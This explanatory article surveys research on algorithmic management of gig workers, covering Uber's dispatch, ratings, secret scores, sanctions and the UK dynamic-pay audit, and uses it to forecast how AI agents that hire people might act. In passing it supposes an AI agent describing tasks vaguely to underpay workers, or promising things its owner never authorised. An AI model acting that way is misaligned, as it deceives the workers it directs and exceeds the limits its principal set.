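# What algorithmic management of gig workers predicts about AI agents directing human labor

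## What are algorithmic management and AI agents?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate and pay for work, and to discipline or dismiss workers, either in place of human managers or alongside them. It is most developed in gig work, where platforms deal with drivers, couriers and freelancers mostly through an app or website. A platform is a company that matches workers with paid tasks and sets some or all of the terms. An AI agent is a newer kind of system that runs on a language model, the technology behind chatbots. A person gives it a goal and a set of tools, and it chooses its own steps towards the goal. Since early 2026, AI agents have posted jobs, hired people and supervised staff on a small scale.

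Researchers have studied algorithmic management for over a decade. The term dates to 2015, when Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *Working with Machines*, used it for "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the company practices that support them. They studied Uber and Lyft, two American ride-hailing companies, and a single ride is still the easiest way to see what the term covers.

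### One trip, from request to rating

*The New Architecture of Control*, a law-review article by Wu, describes how Uber assigns a trip after a passenger enters a destination in the app. The software first gathers a pool of nearby drivers, using their location and estimated time to pick-up. It ranks them by distance, traffic, predicted trip length, the local balance of supply and demand, and how often each driver has accepted requests. Then it offers the trip to selected drivers according to the ranking. Assigning trips is a managerial task that a dispatcher would do in a taxi office. When Lee and colleagues did their research, drivers had 15 seconds to accept a trip and could refuse only by letting the time run out.

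The software also sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. It estimates the fare from distance, duration, traffic and current demand, and applies a multiplier, known as surge pricing, when demand exceeds the supply of drivers. Around 2014, drivers received a constant 80 per cent of the fare, including surges. Now a separate formula sets their pay, so the take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps, can differ from one trip to the next. Pay that an algorithm calculates separately for each task, and that may differ between workers, is called dynamic pay.

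During the trip, the driver's phone sends its location, and afterwards the passenger gives a rating of up to five stars. The software adds the trip to a rolling record of acceptances, cancellations, completed trips and ratings. According to Wu, the acceptance rate for Uber's food couriers covers the 100 most recent requests. This process monitors and evaluates workers, but much of the evaluation comes from customers, who have no managerial responsibility for it.

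The platform then uses this record to reward or penalize drivers. Drivers with high scores may get priority in dispatch, bonuses or a higher status tier, while those below a threshold may lose access to desirable trips. The most severe penalty is deactivation, in which the platform suspends or closes a worker's account, ending their access to work. A separate system looks for signs of fraud, such as duplicate accounts, and can suspend a driver automatically. Some of these cases go to human review, in which a person with the authority and information to change an automated decision reconsiders it.

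Little of this requires artificial intelligence in any strong sense. Wu points out that many systems consist of simple conditional rules. Such a system might show a worker fewer tasks if their acceptance rate falls below a set percentage, or suspend them if their rating falls below a set score. Other systems use machine learning to forecast demand or adjust pay, and revise their predictions as data come in.

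### The six functions

The ride shows one company's arrangement. *Algorithms at Work*, a review by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), is the standard reference for a scheme that also covers warehouses, freelance marketplaces and offices. It starts from the economist Richard Edwards's 1979 argument that employers control work by directing it, evaluating it and disciplining workers, and that workers push back. For each of these three kinds of control, the review lists two things that employers use algorithms to do.

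| Heading | Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting | Shows only some information and permits only some actions | A delivery app shows couriers a selection of the available shifts |
| Direction | Recommending | Prompts the worker towards the decision that the designer prefers | Uber suggests a rest to a driver whose braking looks erratic |
| Evaluation | Recording | Collects and reports detailed data, often in real time | A warehouse scanner logs lateness and searches in the wrong bin |
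| Evaluation | Rating | Turns scores and other data into a measure or forecast of performance | A company gives each contractor one score, drawn from managers, peers and clients |
| Discipline | Replacing | Removes workers quickly or automatically and finds substitutes | Upwork, a freelance marketplace, closes accounts that send many proposals and win no projects |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Gives workers who perform or comply more work, higher pay or more flexibility at once | A sales office runs a basketball-themed game that scores each closed deal |

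Employers performed these functions before algorithms, using the speed of an assembly line to direct workers and the rules in a personnel handbook to discipline them. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms differ from both in four ways: they can draw on far more kinds of data, give instant feedback, respond to many parties together, and remain opaque to the people they affect. Each of these properties may cause some of the effects discussed later, and an effect caused by instant feedback may not appear where feedback is slow.

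One managerial act, setting the basic price of a task, fits the scheme poorly. The price is partly a reward and partly a signal about where to work, but it also determines how a platform and its workers divide the customer's money. Pay therefore needs a separate analysis.

### How many people work this way

Estimates of the number of gig workers vary widely. Labour surveys seldom measure gig work, and platforms treat their data as commercially sensitive. The World Bank's 2023 report *Working Without Borders* gives a range of 154 million to 435 million people, or 4.4 to 12.5 per cent of the world's labour force. The low and high figures come from different methods.

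For the lower figure, researchers collected registered-worker counts for about 60 per cent of the platforms they had mapped and used a statistical model to predict the rest from web traffic. They divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which a worker registers. The result counts people with accounts, many of whom may never take a task. The report gives the number of active workers as 52 million in one place and 60 million in another.

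The higher figure comes from an online survey of 7,015 people in 17 low- and middle-income countries, 956 of whom did online gig work. The researchers used each country's share of traffic to gig platforms to scale the answers up to whole regions, then added an estimate for North America. The figure includes about 106 million people who spend under ten hours a week on gig work and earn less than a quarter of their income from it. When checked against labour-force data for Vietnam and the Philippines, the full count was more than four times too high, so the top of the range deserves little weight. The count of people whose main occupation is gig work was accurate to within about 20 per cent.

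Both figures also leave out drivers and couriers, because the World Bank counted only tasks done entirely online. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) nevertheless gives the same range as the number of platform workers in general. Uber alone reported a record 10.2 million drivers and couriers, who earned over $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 26 Prepared Remarks*, 2026).

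Ordinary employers use the same kinds of software. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to the OECD's summary of the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of managers in the United States said their firms had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure averaged 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40 per cent in Japan.

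These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counted as an adopter if it had any one of 15 uses for the tools, from allocating work schedules to sanctioning poor performance. Tools for sanctions were much rarer, at 14 per cent across all the countries. The rates also don't show how many workers in each firm are affected. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 42 per cent of workers in the European Union face a weak combination of digital monitoring and algorithmic management, and only 2 per cent face the full set. Outside the platforms, then, software commonly does a little of a manager's job but rarely does nearly all of it.

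### The principal-agent problem

When one party acts for another, economists call the party who wants something done the principal and the party who does it the agent. The two want somewhat different things, and the agent usually knows something the principal does not. This is information asymmetry, in which one side knows things that matter to the other and can withhold them.

Hidden knowledge is what the agent knows before any deal and the company doesn't. A courier knows how skilled he is and what other work he could get, while the company can only guess. If it offers too little, good couriers go elsewhere, but if it offers more, it overpays those who would have come for less. Hidden effort comes after the deal. The company cannot see how carefully the courier handles a parcel, and if the parcel breaks, the cause may have been carelessness or bad luck. The pay also has to beat the courier's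 alternatives, and economists call the lowest pay he would accept for a task his reservation wage.

A small example with invented numbers shows how these fit together. Suppose that a courier could earn $15 elsewhere in the time a delivery takes, and that careful handling costs him effort worth $4. With care, 90 per cent of parcels arrive intact, and without it 60 per cent. A company that could watch him would simply pay $19 for a careful delivery. A company that cannot watch might pay a base wage *w* plus a bonus *b* for every intact parcel, and it then has to meet two conditions:

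- Care must be worth the courier's while: 0.9*b* − 4 ≥ 0.6*b*, so the bonus must be at least $13.33.
- The job must match his alternative: *w* + 0.9*b* − 4 ≥ 15, so with that bonus the base wage must be at least $7.

The average cost is $19 again, but the courier now bears a risk, because one careful delivery in ten still goes wrong and he then receives $7. If he dislikes that risk, he will want more than $19 on average, and the company pays the difference because it can't see his effort. In this model, recording and rating couriers are ways to avoid paying that difference.

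In the textbook version, the worker has information that the company lacks. On a platform, the company also withholds a lot of information from workers, including information about demand, other workers' pay and the rules for assigning jobs. The evidence on what companies withhold needs separate treatment.

### AI agents and the three-link chain

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that works towards a goal using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment method. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and produces the next action as text. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the goal is met or the system reaches a limit.

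A food company might want photographs of its products on the shelves of twenty shops by Friday, for at most $600. Uber's dispatch software couldn't handle this request because it only matches drivers to trips. An AI agent with suitable tools could write an advertisement, choose where to post it, offer $20 a shop, pick among the applicants, reject a blurred picture, and raise the offer on Thursday for the three shops that nobody had taken. It would have restricted, rated and rewarded people without anyone at the company specifying those steps.

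Gig work, at its simplest, is a chain with two links:

platform → worker

The company's staff choose the rules, or choose the quantity that a learning system is to increase, and the software applies them. In terms of who acts for whom, the software belongs to the platform's link. Customers complicate the picture, because they pay and give ratings, but they do not direct the system. With an AI agent the chain has three links:

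human principal → AI agent → worker

The AI agent in the middle acts as an agent for the person who set the goal and as a principal to the worker. Hidden effort can therefore arise in both relationships. The person who set the goal may see only a report that the photographs are in, and not the terms on which people took them. The AI agent cannot see the shop directly and depends on the pictures and messages that the worker sends. The condition about alternatives applies only to the worker, since an AI agent has no reservation wage. When the AI agent hires through a marketplace, the platform is a fourth party with its own rules and fees.

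A result from the shorter chain applies to the longer one when its cause is also present there, even though the manager is new. Suppose drivers on some platform turn down many trips. They might do so because the app hides the destination, because they could earn more elsewhere, or because they resent taking orders from software. Each explanation implies something different for the photographs. If hidden destinations are the cause, a worker who can read the shop's address in the advertisement should behave differently from the drivers. If low pay is the cause, an AI agent that offers the same pay will face the same refusals. If resentment of software is the cause, better information and better pay will prevent only some of the refusals.

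Comparisons between platforms help to separate such causes. Kellogg and colleagues describe research on platforms that offer similar small online tasks under different designs. Amazon Mechanical Turk is an open market in which workers compete for each task, while CloudFactory resembles an assembly line. An effect that appears on only one of them is unlikely to come from software management itself, so forecasting whether AI agents will produce it requires knowing which design theirs resembles. Other causes, such as the number of people competing for work or the law that treats them as independent contractors, lie outside the software and can persist whatever kind of system does the hiring.

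The method can predict only effects whose causes were already present on the platforms. A dispatch system could not misinterpret a goal or promise a worker something its owner had not authorised, so evidence about such errors has to come from AI agents themselves.

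## What do gig workers not know about the system that manages them?

The first close studies of platform work found that workers lacked a lot of information. For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) followed Uber drivers from December 2014 to September 2015, gathering about 1,350 items, mostly from five online driver forums, and interviewing seven drivers in depth. Lee and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities, spoke to 12 passengers and analysed 128 forum posts. For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) drew on over three years of interviews, archives and observation as a registered user of a freelance platform.

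Interviews and forum posts can show how a rule works and how some people respond to it, but not how common each response is. Rosenblat and Stark warn that forum users may hold stronger opinions than other drivers, and 19 of the 21 drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed worked part time. Even so, an app feature such as a hidden destination could affect any driver who used the app.

The platforms withheld four kinds of information from workers: the details of a task before they accepted it, how their pay was calculated, how they were evaluated, and why they were sanctioned. Each affects workers' behaviour differently, and platforms have since disclosed far more about some than others.

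### The task before acceptance

In 2015, Uber showed drivers neither the destination nor the fare before they accepted a trip. A driver in North Carolina told Rosenblat and Stark that he might drive 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. Very short trips paid the minimum fare, which was $5 in Savannah, Georgia. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 per cent of the remaining $4, so the driver received at most $3.20 before fuel and other costs. Refusing such trips was risky because Uber expected drivers to accept 80 or 90 per cent of requests and could deactivate those who cancelled too often.

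Suppose a driver values her time at £15 an hour, and Uber offers her £12 for a trip that is equally likely to last 20 minutes or 60. She gains £7 if the trip lasts 20 minutes, because that much of her time is worth £5, and loses £3 if it lasts the full hour.

- If she can see how long the trip is, she accepts only the short one. Her average gain per offer is ½ × £7 + ½ × £0 = £3.50.
- If she can't see it, she compares £12 with the average cost of her time, which is £10, and accepts both. Her average gain is ½ × £7 − ½ × £3 = £2.

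Hiding the length costs the driver £1.50 per offer, and the platform gets the long trip served at a price an informed driver would refuse. But if the pay fell below £10, a driver with no information would turn down every trip. An AI agent, or anyone else who offers a flat price for tasks of uneven length, can gain in the same way by describing the tasks vaguely.

Drivers partly made up for the missing details by choosing where and when to switch on the app. Some of the drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed went downtown at lunchtime, when they could expect a run of short rides. Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers in the north-eastern United States in late 2023 for *Rideshare Transparency*. One had given up on choosing trips and set his app to accept every request automatically, because requests arrived while he was driving and each one he missed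 lowered his acceptance rate, so he sometimes took trips that paid very little for the distance. Another driver said that people in lower status tiers saw less information about each trip, which means that Uber was using information as a reward.

### The pay formula

Uber's basic rates were public in 2015. In New York City they were $0.40 a minute and $2.15 a mile, so a driver who knew the route could estimate the pay. Surge pricing was much harder to predict. The app showed drivers a map of the areas where fares had risen, but the multiplier depended on the passenger's location, not the driver's. A driver could enter an area where fares were 3.5 times the normal rate and receive a request from a neighboring area where they were 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers converged on an area that the surge ended.

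Rosenblat and Stark also found that Uber described measured and forecast demand in much the same language. When one driver complained that a supposedly busy night was slow, a support representative replied that the prediction was based on previous years' data. Drivers learned to discount these signals. More than half of those whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said that surge information did not influence them, and forum regulars advised newcomers not to chase surges.

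Uber later gave drivers more information about each trip but less about how it set their pay. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) described Upfront Fares, a feature then in 24 American cities. Drivers could see the fare, pick-up point and destination before accepting a trip, but an algorithm set the fare, and Uber did not say whether it had named all the factors involved. Sam Vance, a driver in Ohio, had averaged about $1 a mile under the old system. Under the new one, he received $14 of the $30 a passenger paid for a 20.9-mile trip. A few trips by one driver can't establish that pay fell generally, and Uber reported no effect on earnings in the pilot cities. An audit has since examined Uber's pay more closely.

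Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) confirms that the company no longer posts rates for time and distance where Upfront Fares applies. Uber argues that drivers don't need these rates because they see each fare before deciding whether to take the trip. A driver can use the fare to check whether an offer meets the minimum she would accept, but she can't tell from it whether the same trip would have paid more last month or would pay another driver more.

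Pay is also the main subject of drivers' complaints about missing information. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort over a million Reddit posts and comments from 2019 to 2022, and counted 31,340 complaints about missing, misleading or hard-to-find information. About 37 per cent concerned bonuses and other promotions, 29 per cent fares, 23 per cent the assignment of trips, and 11 per cent routes. These counts are approximate, because in a sample the researchers checked by hand, they had identified only 55 per cent of the concerns that the model extracted in its first pass. Later steps filtered out some of the errors. Most of the posts also predate the wider launch of Upfront Fares.

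### The evaluation criteria

Uber drivers knew roughly what rating they needed. The company averaged their last 500 rated trips, and in most places they had to keep that average above about 4.6 out of 5. They often didn't know why a passenger had marked them down, but they could tell roughly how close they were to the threshold. Lee and colleagues found that drivers who were safely above it tended to stop worrying about individual ratings.

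In *Opaque Algorithms Are Creating an Invisible Cage for Platform Workers* (2021), a summary for the Marxist Sociology blog, Rahman explains that nearly all the freelancers studied once had close to five stars, so the ratings did little to help clients choose. The platform then introduced a new score and kept its criteria secret. At the end of a project, a freelancer's score might rise, fall or stay the same for no visible reason. Even the most successful freelancers could not work out the rules. Some thought they had, but found that the algorithm had changed or treated someone else differently. Rahman calls this an "invisible cage", a form of control in which workers cannot predict the criteria for success or changes to them.

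Some freelancers experimented to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform, depending on how much they relied on it for work and whether their scores had fallen. Those who relied on it and had lost points tried, for example, to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, although the platform could suspend them for this. Those with other options looked for work outside it. The platform lost fees in the first case and risked losing workers in the second. Hiding a destination gets a driver to do something specific that the platform wants, whereas a secret score lets the platform sort workers but doesn't show them how to improve.

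On marketplaces where clients pick from a list, a hidden score can also determine who gets noticed. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how Freelancer.com ranks bids by a reputation score based on the number and strength of a worker's past reviews.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the platform gives each application a hidden numerical score. The score depends mostly on the worker's reputation and past performance on the platform, and ignores the price and text of the proposal. A freelancer who loses a job may therefore not know whether the client disliked the bid or never scrolled down to it.

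Platforms now publish some of the criteria. Upwork bases its Job Success Score on contract outcomes and client feedback, and warns freelancers that they may struggle to reach new clients with a score below 79 per cent, according to *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (Hasan and Hasan, 2026). Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, defines its response rate as the share of first messages answered within 24 hours over the past 90 days. Other guidance is vaguer. Taskrabbit, which matches clients with people for odd jobs, tells workers that their place in searches depends on availability, location, pricing and "business factors", which could cover almost anything (Wang, 2026, *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*).

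### The reasons for a sanction

Workers often learn that a platform has penalized them without learning why. Hasan and Hasan interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, who described 36 incidents in which they fell in the rankings or faced account restrictions. The freelancers blamed 27 of these on opaque platform rules rather than any particular event. One man said Fiverr had banned his profile several times, and he attributed the bans to his being in Bangladesh.

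A worker who isn't told the reason for a penalty can't supply facts that the platform lacks. When the Bangladeshi government shut down the internet in July 2024, one web designer lost five of her seven or so clients. The two who stayed had seen news of the shutdown on the BBC. Across the study, 21 power cuts, internet failures and other breakdowns led to lasting penalties. In 17 of those cases the penalty came through clients, most of whom left or hired someone else. If a client misreads a worker's silence and leaves a bad rating, it stays on the worker's record with no explanation of what happened.

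Workers who know what they are accused of can use evidence to get a penalty reversed. One Texas driver told Rosenblat and Stark that Uber had cut his pay for a trip by roughly half after the passenger complained about the route. He sent dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber restored the money. More often, drivers who wrote to the company received template replies, and some added "escalate to manager" to their messages, hoping to reach a person with authority.

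In Chicago, fewer than 4 per cent of over 30,000 removed drivers got their accounts back, according to city data in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026). Drivers say the appeals process favours the companies. The reinstatement rate alone can't show whether they are right, since it would also be low if most removals were justified or if few drivers appealed.

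A freelancer who gradually drops down the search results has even less to contest, because there may be no single decision to appeal. Wang points out that weaker demand, a change in clients' tastes, an edited profile and an intervention by the platform can all lead to the same lack of work.

### How drivers build theories of the system

Drivers rarely meet at work, so they compare notes online. Lee and colleagues describe a new driver who asked a forum how to raise her rating of 4.63 after 38 rides. Within two hours, about 50 comments offered practical tips and reassurance that ratings settle down over time. Drivers who asked for such help often reported that the advice had worked.

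Forums were less helpful with questions about assignment and surge pricing, because they can only spread what some drivers already know. When a driver complained about getting a request from across the city although other cars were closer, colleagues sympathized but couldn't explain it. Others joked about a surge area that extended into a lake.

Drivers don't know exactly how the algorithm assigns trips, so they form theories. Some on Reddit have suggested that a high acceptance rate brings more lucrative trips, that logging off to work for a rival puts them at the back of the queue, and that the algorithm favours newcomers. A single driver can hardly test these theories, because demand and the number of other drivers change at the same time. Drivers could make some comparisons when rates were published. One New Jersey driver showed Nagaraj Rao and colleagues rate cards listing $1.23 a mile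 for pick-ups east of a highway and $0.70 for those to the west.

Drivers act on their theories whether or not they are true. A woman told the same researchers that she hesitated over late-night trips to certain neighbourhoods, but did not cancel them because she feared damaging her rating. A wrong guess can also hurt the platform. One driver whom Lee and colleagues interviewed received a distant request when three other cars seemed much nearer, assumed that the system had made a mistake, and refused. Another had driven as far as 17 miles to a pick-up, believing that no one else was closer. Platforms may get more requests accepted by hiding destinations, but drivers can turn down requests when they aren't told why they were assigned them.

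### The case for secrecy

Platforms and researchers have given three main reasons for withholding information from workers: to stop them from cherry-picking tasks, to keep them from discriminating against customers by destination, and to make fraud harder.

California provides a test of the argument about cherry-picking. In early 2020, Uber began showing drivers there the time, distance, destination and estimated fare of every trip before they accepted it (Uber, *Keeping you in the driver's seat*). The following year, the company said that a third of its California drivers were refusing more than 80 per cent of requests (Fox Business, *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*). In May 2021 it limited the details to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests, citing a 56 per cent increase in pick-up times (Uber, *Upcoming changes to the Driver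 app*, 2021).

The increase had other possible causes. Uber had also let California drivers raise their own fares and had stopped giving passengers a fixed price in advance. The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021) reported that drivers were scarce as the pandemic eased. Uber's figures do not separate these effects.

A year later, giving drivers more information coincided with better service. *Only on Uber*, by Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi (2022), reports that drivers completed more trips and passengers waited less in the cities that tested Upfront Fares. The most likely explanation for the difference from California is pay. In California, basic pay still depended on time and distance, so unattractive trips stayed unattractive. Under Upfront Fares, Uber could pay more for a long pick-up, and a spokesperson told The Markup that drivers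 would earn less on longer trips and more on shorter ones. This explanation is an inference, because both accounts come from Uber and the pilot changed pay and information together.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the platform reveals the length of each trip but now pays £9 for the short one and £15 for the long one. The driver gains £4 on the short trip and breaks even on the long one, so she has no reason to refuse either. The platform still pays £12 on average, and her average gain is still £2, the same as when she had no information. She no longer loses money on any trip, but she doesn't get the extra £1.50 either. Cherry-picking is a real problem, but a platform can solve it by adjusting prices instead of hiding information. An AI agent that can set a separate price for each task would have less need to hide what the task involves.

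Preventing discrimination is a stronger reason for hiding destinations, because a driver who can't see where a passenger is going can't refuse on that basis, a benefit Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge. The protection was only partial, since drivers in the study by Lee and colleagues avoided neighbourhoods they considered dangerous by choosing where to work. Uber now shows the destination and lets drivers decline trips, but its rules forbid declining to avoid a neighbourhood because of the people or businesses there. Comparing refusals by neighbourhood before and after the change would test whether the rule protects passengers as well as hiding destinations did, but Uber's announcements don't include those figures.

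Preventing fraud is a stronger reason to hide evaluation criteria than to hide other information. Rahman found that workers could easily game the original five-star ratings, and people who know exactly how a score works can aim for a high score instead of good work. But a driver can't manipulate a trip's destination or a passenger's complaint. A platform could tell a driver what it accuses him of without revealing how its software detects duplicate accounts. Wang similarly argues that workers should see the reasons for significant decisions, while clients' information and commercially sensitive details stay private.

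## How do algorithms set gig pay, and who gains?

Uber's original pay formula gave drivers a fixed share of the passenger's fare, so Uber could not earn more from a trip without paying the driver more as well. When it launched in the UK, it charged passengers by distance and duration and kept a commission of 20 per cent, which it later raised to 25. At 25 per cent, a driver received £15 of a £20 fare, and £30 if high demand doubled the fare to £40.

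Dynamic pay removed the link between the fare and the driver's pay by setting them separately. Uber introduced it in London in February 2023 and across the rest of the UK by that summer. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uber now calculates both amounts from the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other undisclosed factors. On a £20 fare, the driver might now receive £10, or £22, in which case Uber loses money on the trip.

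Uber also took passengers' fares out of drivers' weekly earnings reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid, though some have asked anyway. In the TUC's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a set of interviews published by Britain's trade union federation, a London driver called Mehmet recalls a passenger who paid £25 for a trip that earned him £12.50. Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing drivers the average share of fares it kept each week, but not its share of each trip.

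### An audit through data-access requests

A few trips like Mehmet's can't show how Uber divides fares overall. To get more data, Binns and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at Oxford, used European and British data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, to make these data subject access requests to Uber for them.

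A response typically contained 40 to 45 files from Uber's internal systems. The researchers wrote software to clean and combine the files, removed names and other direct identifiers, and held a workshop where 15 drivers helped decide what to measure. The final dataset covered 258 drivers and over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

This method produces the company's own records, which are more reliable than screenshots or memory, but the records had gaps. No code linked a fare to the matching payment, so the researchers matched them by time. Usable fares were also missing from February 2022 until dynamic pricing began a year later, so the audit has no take rates for individual trips in that year.

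A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. An employment tribunal counted all the time a driver was logged in and available, a view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 on the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

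### Before and after dynamic pay

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, tribunal's definition, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's take rate, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's take rate, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per hour on trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |
| Hourly pay of 114 drivers with records for both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |

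From the year before the change to the year after, hourly pay fell by 14 per cent on the tribunal's definition but only 3 per cent on Uber's, which implies that most of the loss came from waiting. The ratio of the two hourly figures suggests that drivers spent about 60 per cent of their logged-in time on a job before the change and 53 per cent after. Binns and colleagues also measured waiting directly and found that it had risen by more than an hour a week since 2022. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

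Uber's mean take rate did not change, which supports the company's statement that its share has been stable. But the rate on individual trips now varied widely, passing 50 per cent on some, and only 46 per cent of drivers still kept an average of three-quarters of the fare. Uber took a larger share of the more expensive trips, so an average that counts every trip equally can understate its share of total fares. For example, if Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average take rate is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 per cent.

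This helps explain how Uber's revenue per driver hour, after driver pay, could be 38 per cent higher in March 2023 to October 2024 than in January 2020 to February 2022, while its mean take rate stayed the same. The paper marks its main hourly pay figures as adjusted for inflation but not these revenue figures, so rising prices may account for part of the increase.

The researchers tested how predictable pay was by training statistical models to estimate a trip's pay from over 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. They scored the models by R-squared, on which 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023, far worse than guessing the average. The researchers concluded that drivers' accumulated knowledge of what trips pay had lost its value, at least for a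 time.

Other scores in the same table weaken that conclusion. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024. If dynamic pay had broken the relationship between trips and pay, these older models should have failed too. Something peculiar to the 2022 data may have caused part of the collapse. Models trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay well, scoring 0.89, so pay under the new system was not random, and drivers could in principle learn its patterns.

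The evidence on inequality comes from the 114 drivers with records for both years. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar pay beforehand and diverged afterwards, with some convergence late in 2024. However, the researchers had grouped the drivers by whether their pay rose or fell, which would produce some divergence in any year because earnings fluctuate. The divergence is therefore weak evidence that dynamic pay made drivers' pay less equal, though the count of 93 is good evidence that losses were widespread in this sample.

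### Uber's reply and the limits of the audit

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false". It added that drivers see what a trip will pay before accepting it, and that the percentage it keeps has been stable on a weekly average. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), the company also said its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the year before. That total could rise while hourly pay fell if more people drove or drivers worked longer.

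Part of the dispute is about definitions. When Uber calculates its weekly take rate, it subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees from its own share. Binns and colleagues subtracted neither, treating discounts as Uber's choice and fees such as London's congestion charge as costs that drivers had already paid.

The sample is also a small part of a workforce of about 100,000, and drivers who ask a campaign group to request their data may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Drivers in the sample were somewhat younger than London's private-hire drivers as a whole. These differences matter less for the comparison over time, because drivers with a grievance in 2024 were often in the 2022 data too, but drivers whose pay had recently fallen would have had more reason to volunteer.

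The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed during the same period. Drivers at the workshop blamed a recruitment drive for their longer waits, and extra drivers would lengthen waits under any pay formula. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pay on earnings, waiting or predictability. The lack of a comparison group matters less for the variation in take rates, because a fixed commission could not have produced it.

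Oxera, an economics consultancy, later estimated that affected UK drivers had lost a similar amount, £3.44 an hour in real terms, or £5,300 a year since 2021, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. Worker Info Exchange commissioned the estimate for a lawsuit against Uber, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Pay by task and pay by person

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the law professor Dubal (2023) uses the title phrase to name the wider practice of paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on location, behaviour, demand, supply or other factors. The term also covers decisions about who gets which task, because these affect hourly earnings. Dubal compares the practice to price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as it thinks they will pay. A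 platform could likewise pay each worker as little as it thinks they will accept.

This definition covers two practices that economists would separate, varying pay by task and varying pay by person. In the first, a platform might pay more for an airport run at 5 a.m. than at noon, but offer the same sum to whichever driver is closest. In the second, it might offer £10 to a driver who has accepted low offers before and £12 to another driver for the same run at the same moment. Pay by task makes income harder to predict, but only pay by person uses what the platform knows about a driver against them. The UK audit shows that Uber's pay no longer follows a fixed commission, and either practice could explain that.

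In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange filed a claim against Uber in Amsterdam covering about 241,000 drivers. It alleges that an algorithm uses the drivers' data to set a personalised rate for each ride. Uber denies that it adjusts trip prices to an individual driver's behaviour or uses drivers' history of accepting and rejecting trips to personalise offers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

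The company's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had earlier told investors that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", with trips targeted by drivers' preferences and behaviour. Both statements may be true, because Uber could set one price for each trip and still use drivers' histories to decide who sees it. Drivers would then earn different amounts without receiving different offers for the same trip. Dubal's definition would cover this too.

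Two brothers who drive for Uber compared offers by opening their apps in the same room. They saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more, the public radio station WFDD (2023) reported. They compared only a handful of offers, so small differences in timing or route could explain the gap.

*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, a preliminary draft by the economist Kala (2025), is the most direct statistical test. It uses 1.9 million trips by 647 American drivers between 2021 and 2025. Uber replaced its posted rates with Upfront Fares in some states in March 2022 and in others that September, while 15 of the states in the data kept the old system. Kala could therefore compare pay changes in states that switched with those in states that did not, which the UK audit could not do.

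Pay per trip fell in the states that switched, but the draft's estimates of the fall range from $0.69 to $2.41, and some are too imprecise to exclude zero. Drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more. A rejection rate 10 percentage points lower was associated with a further loss of 11 cents a trip, although this result is only weakly significant. Pay differences between drivers also widened after the switch. Kala argues that the algorithm had used drivers' rejections to learn who would work for less.

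The same pattern has a simpler explanation. Upfront Fares also let drivers see the fare before accepting a trip, so choosy drivers could now turn down badly paid trips. Their average pay would rise relative to that of drivers who accepted everything, even if Uber made identical offers to both. Kala's data contain no rejected offers, so they can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

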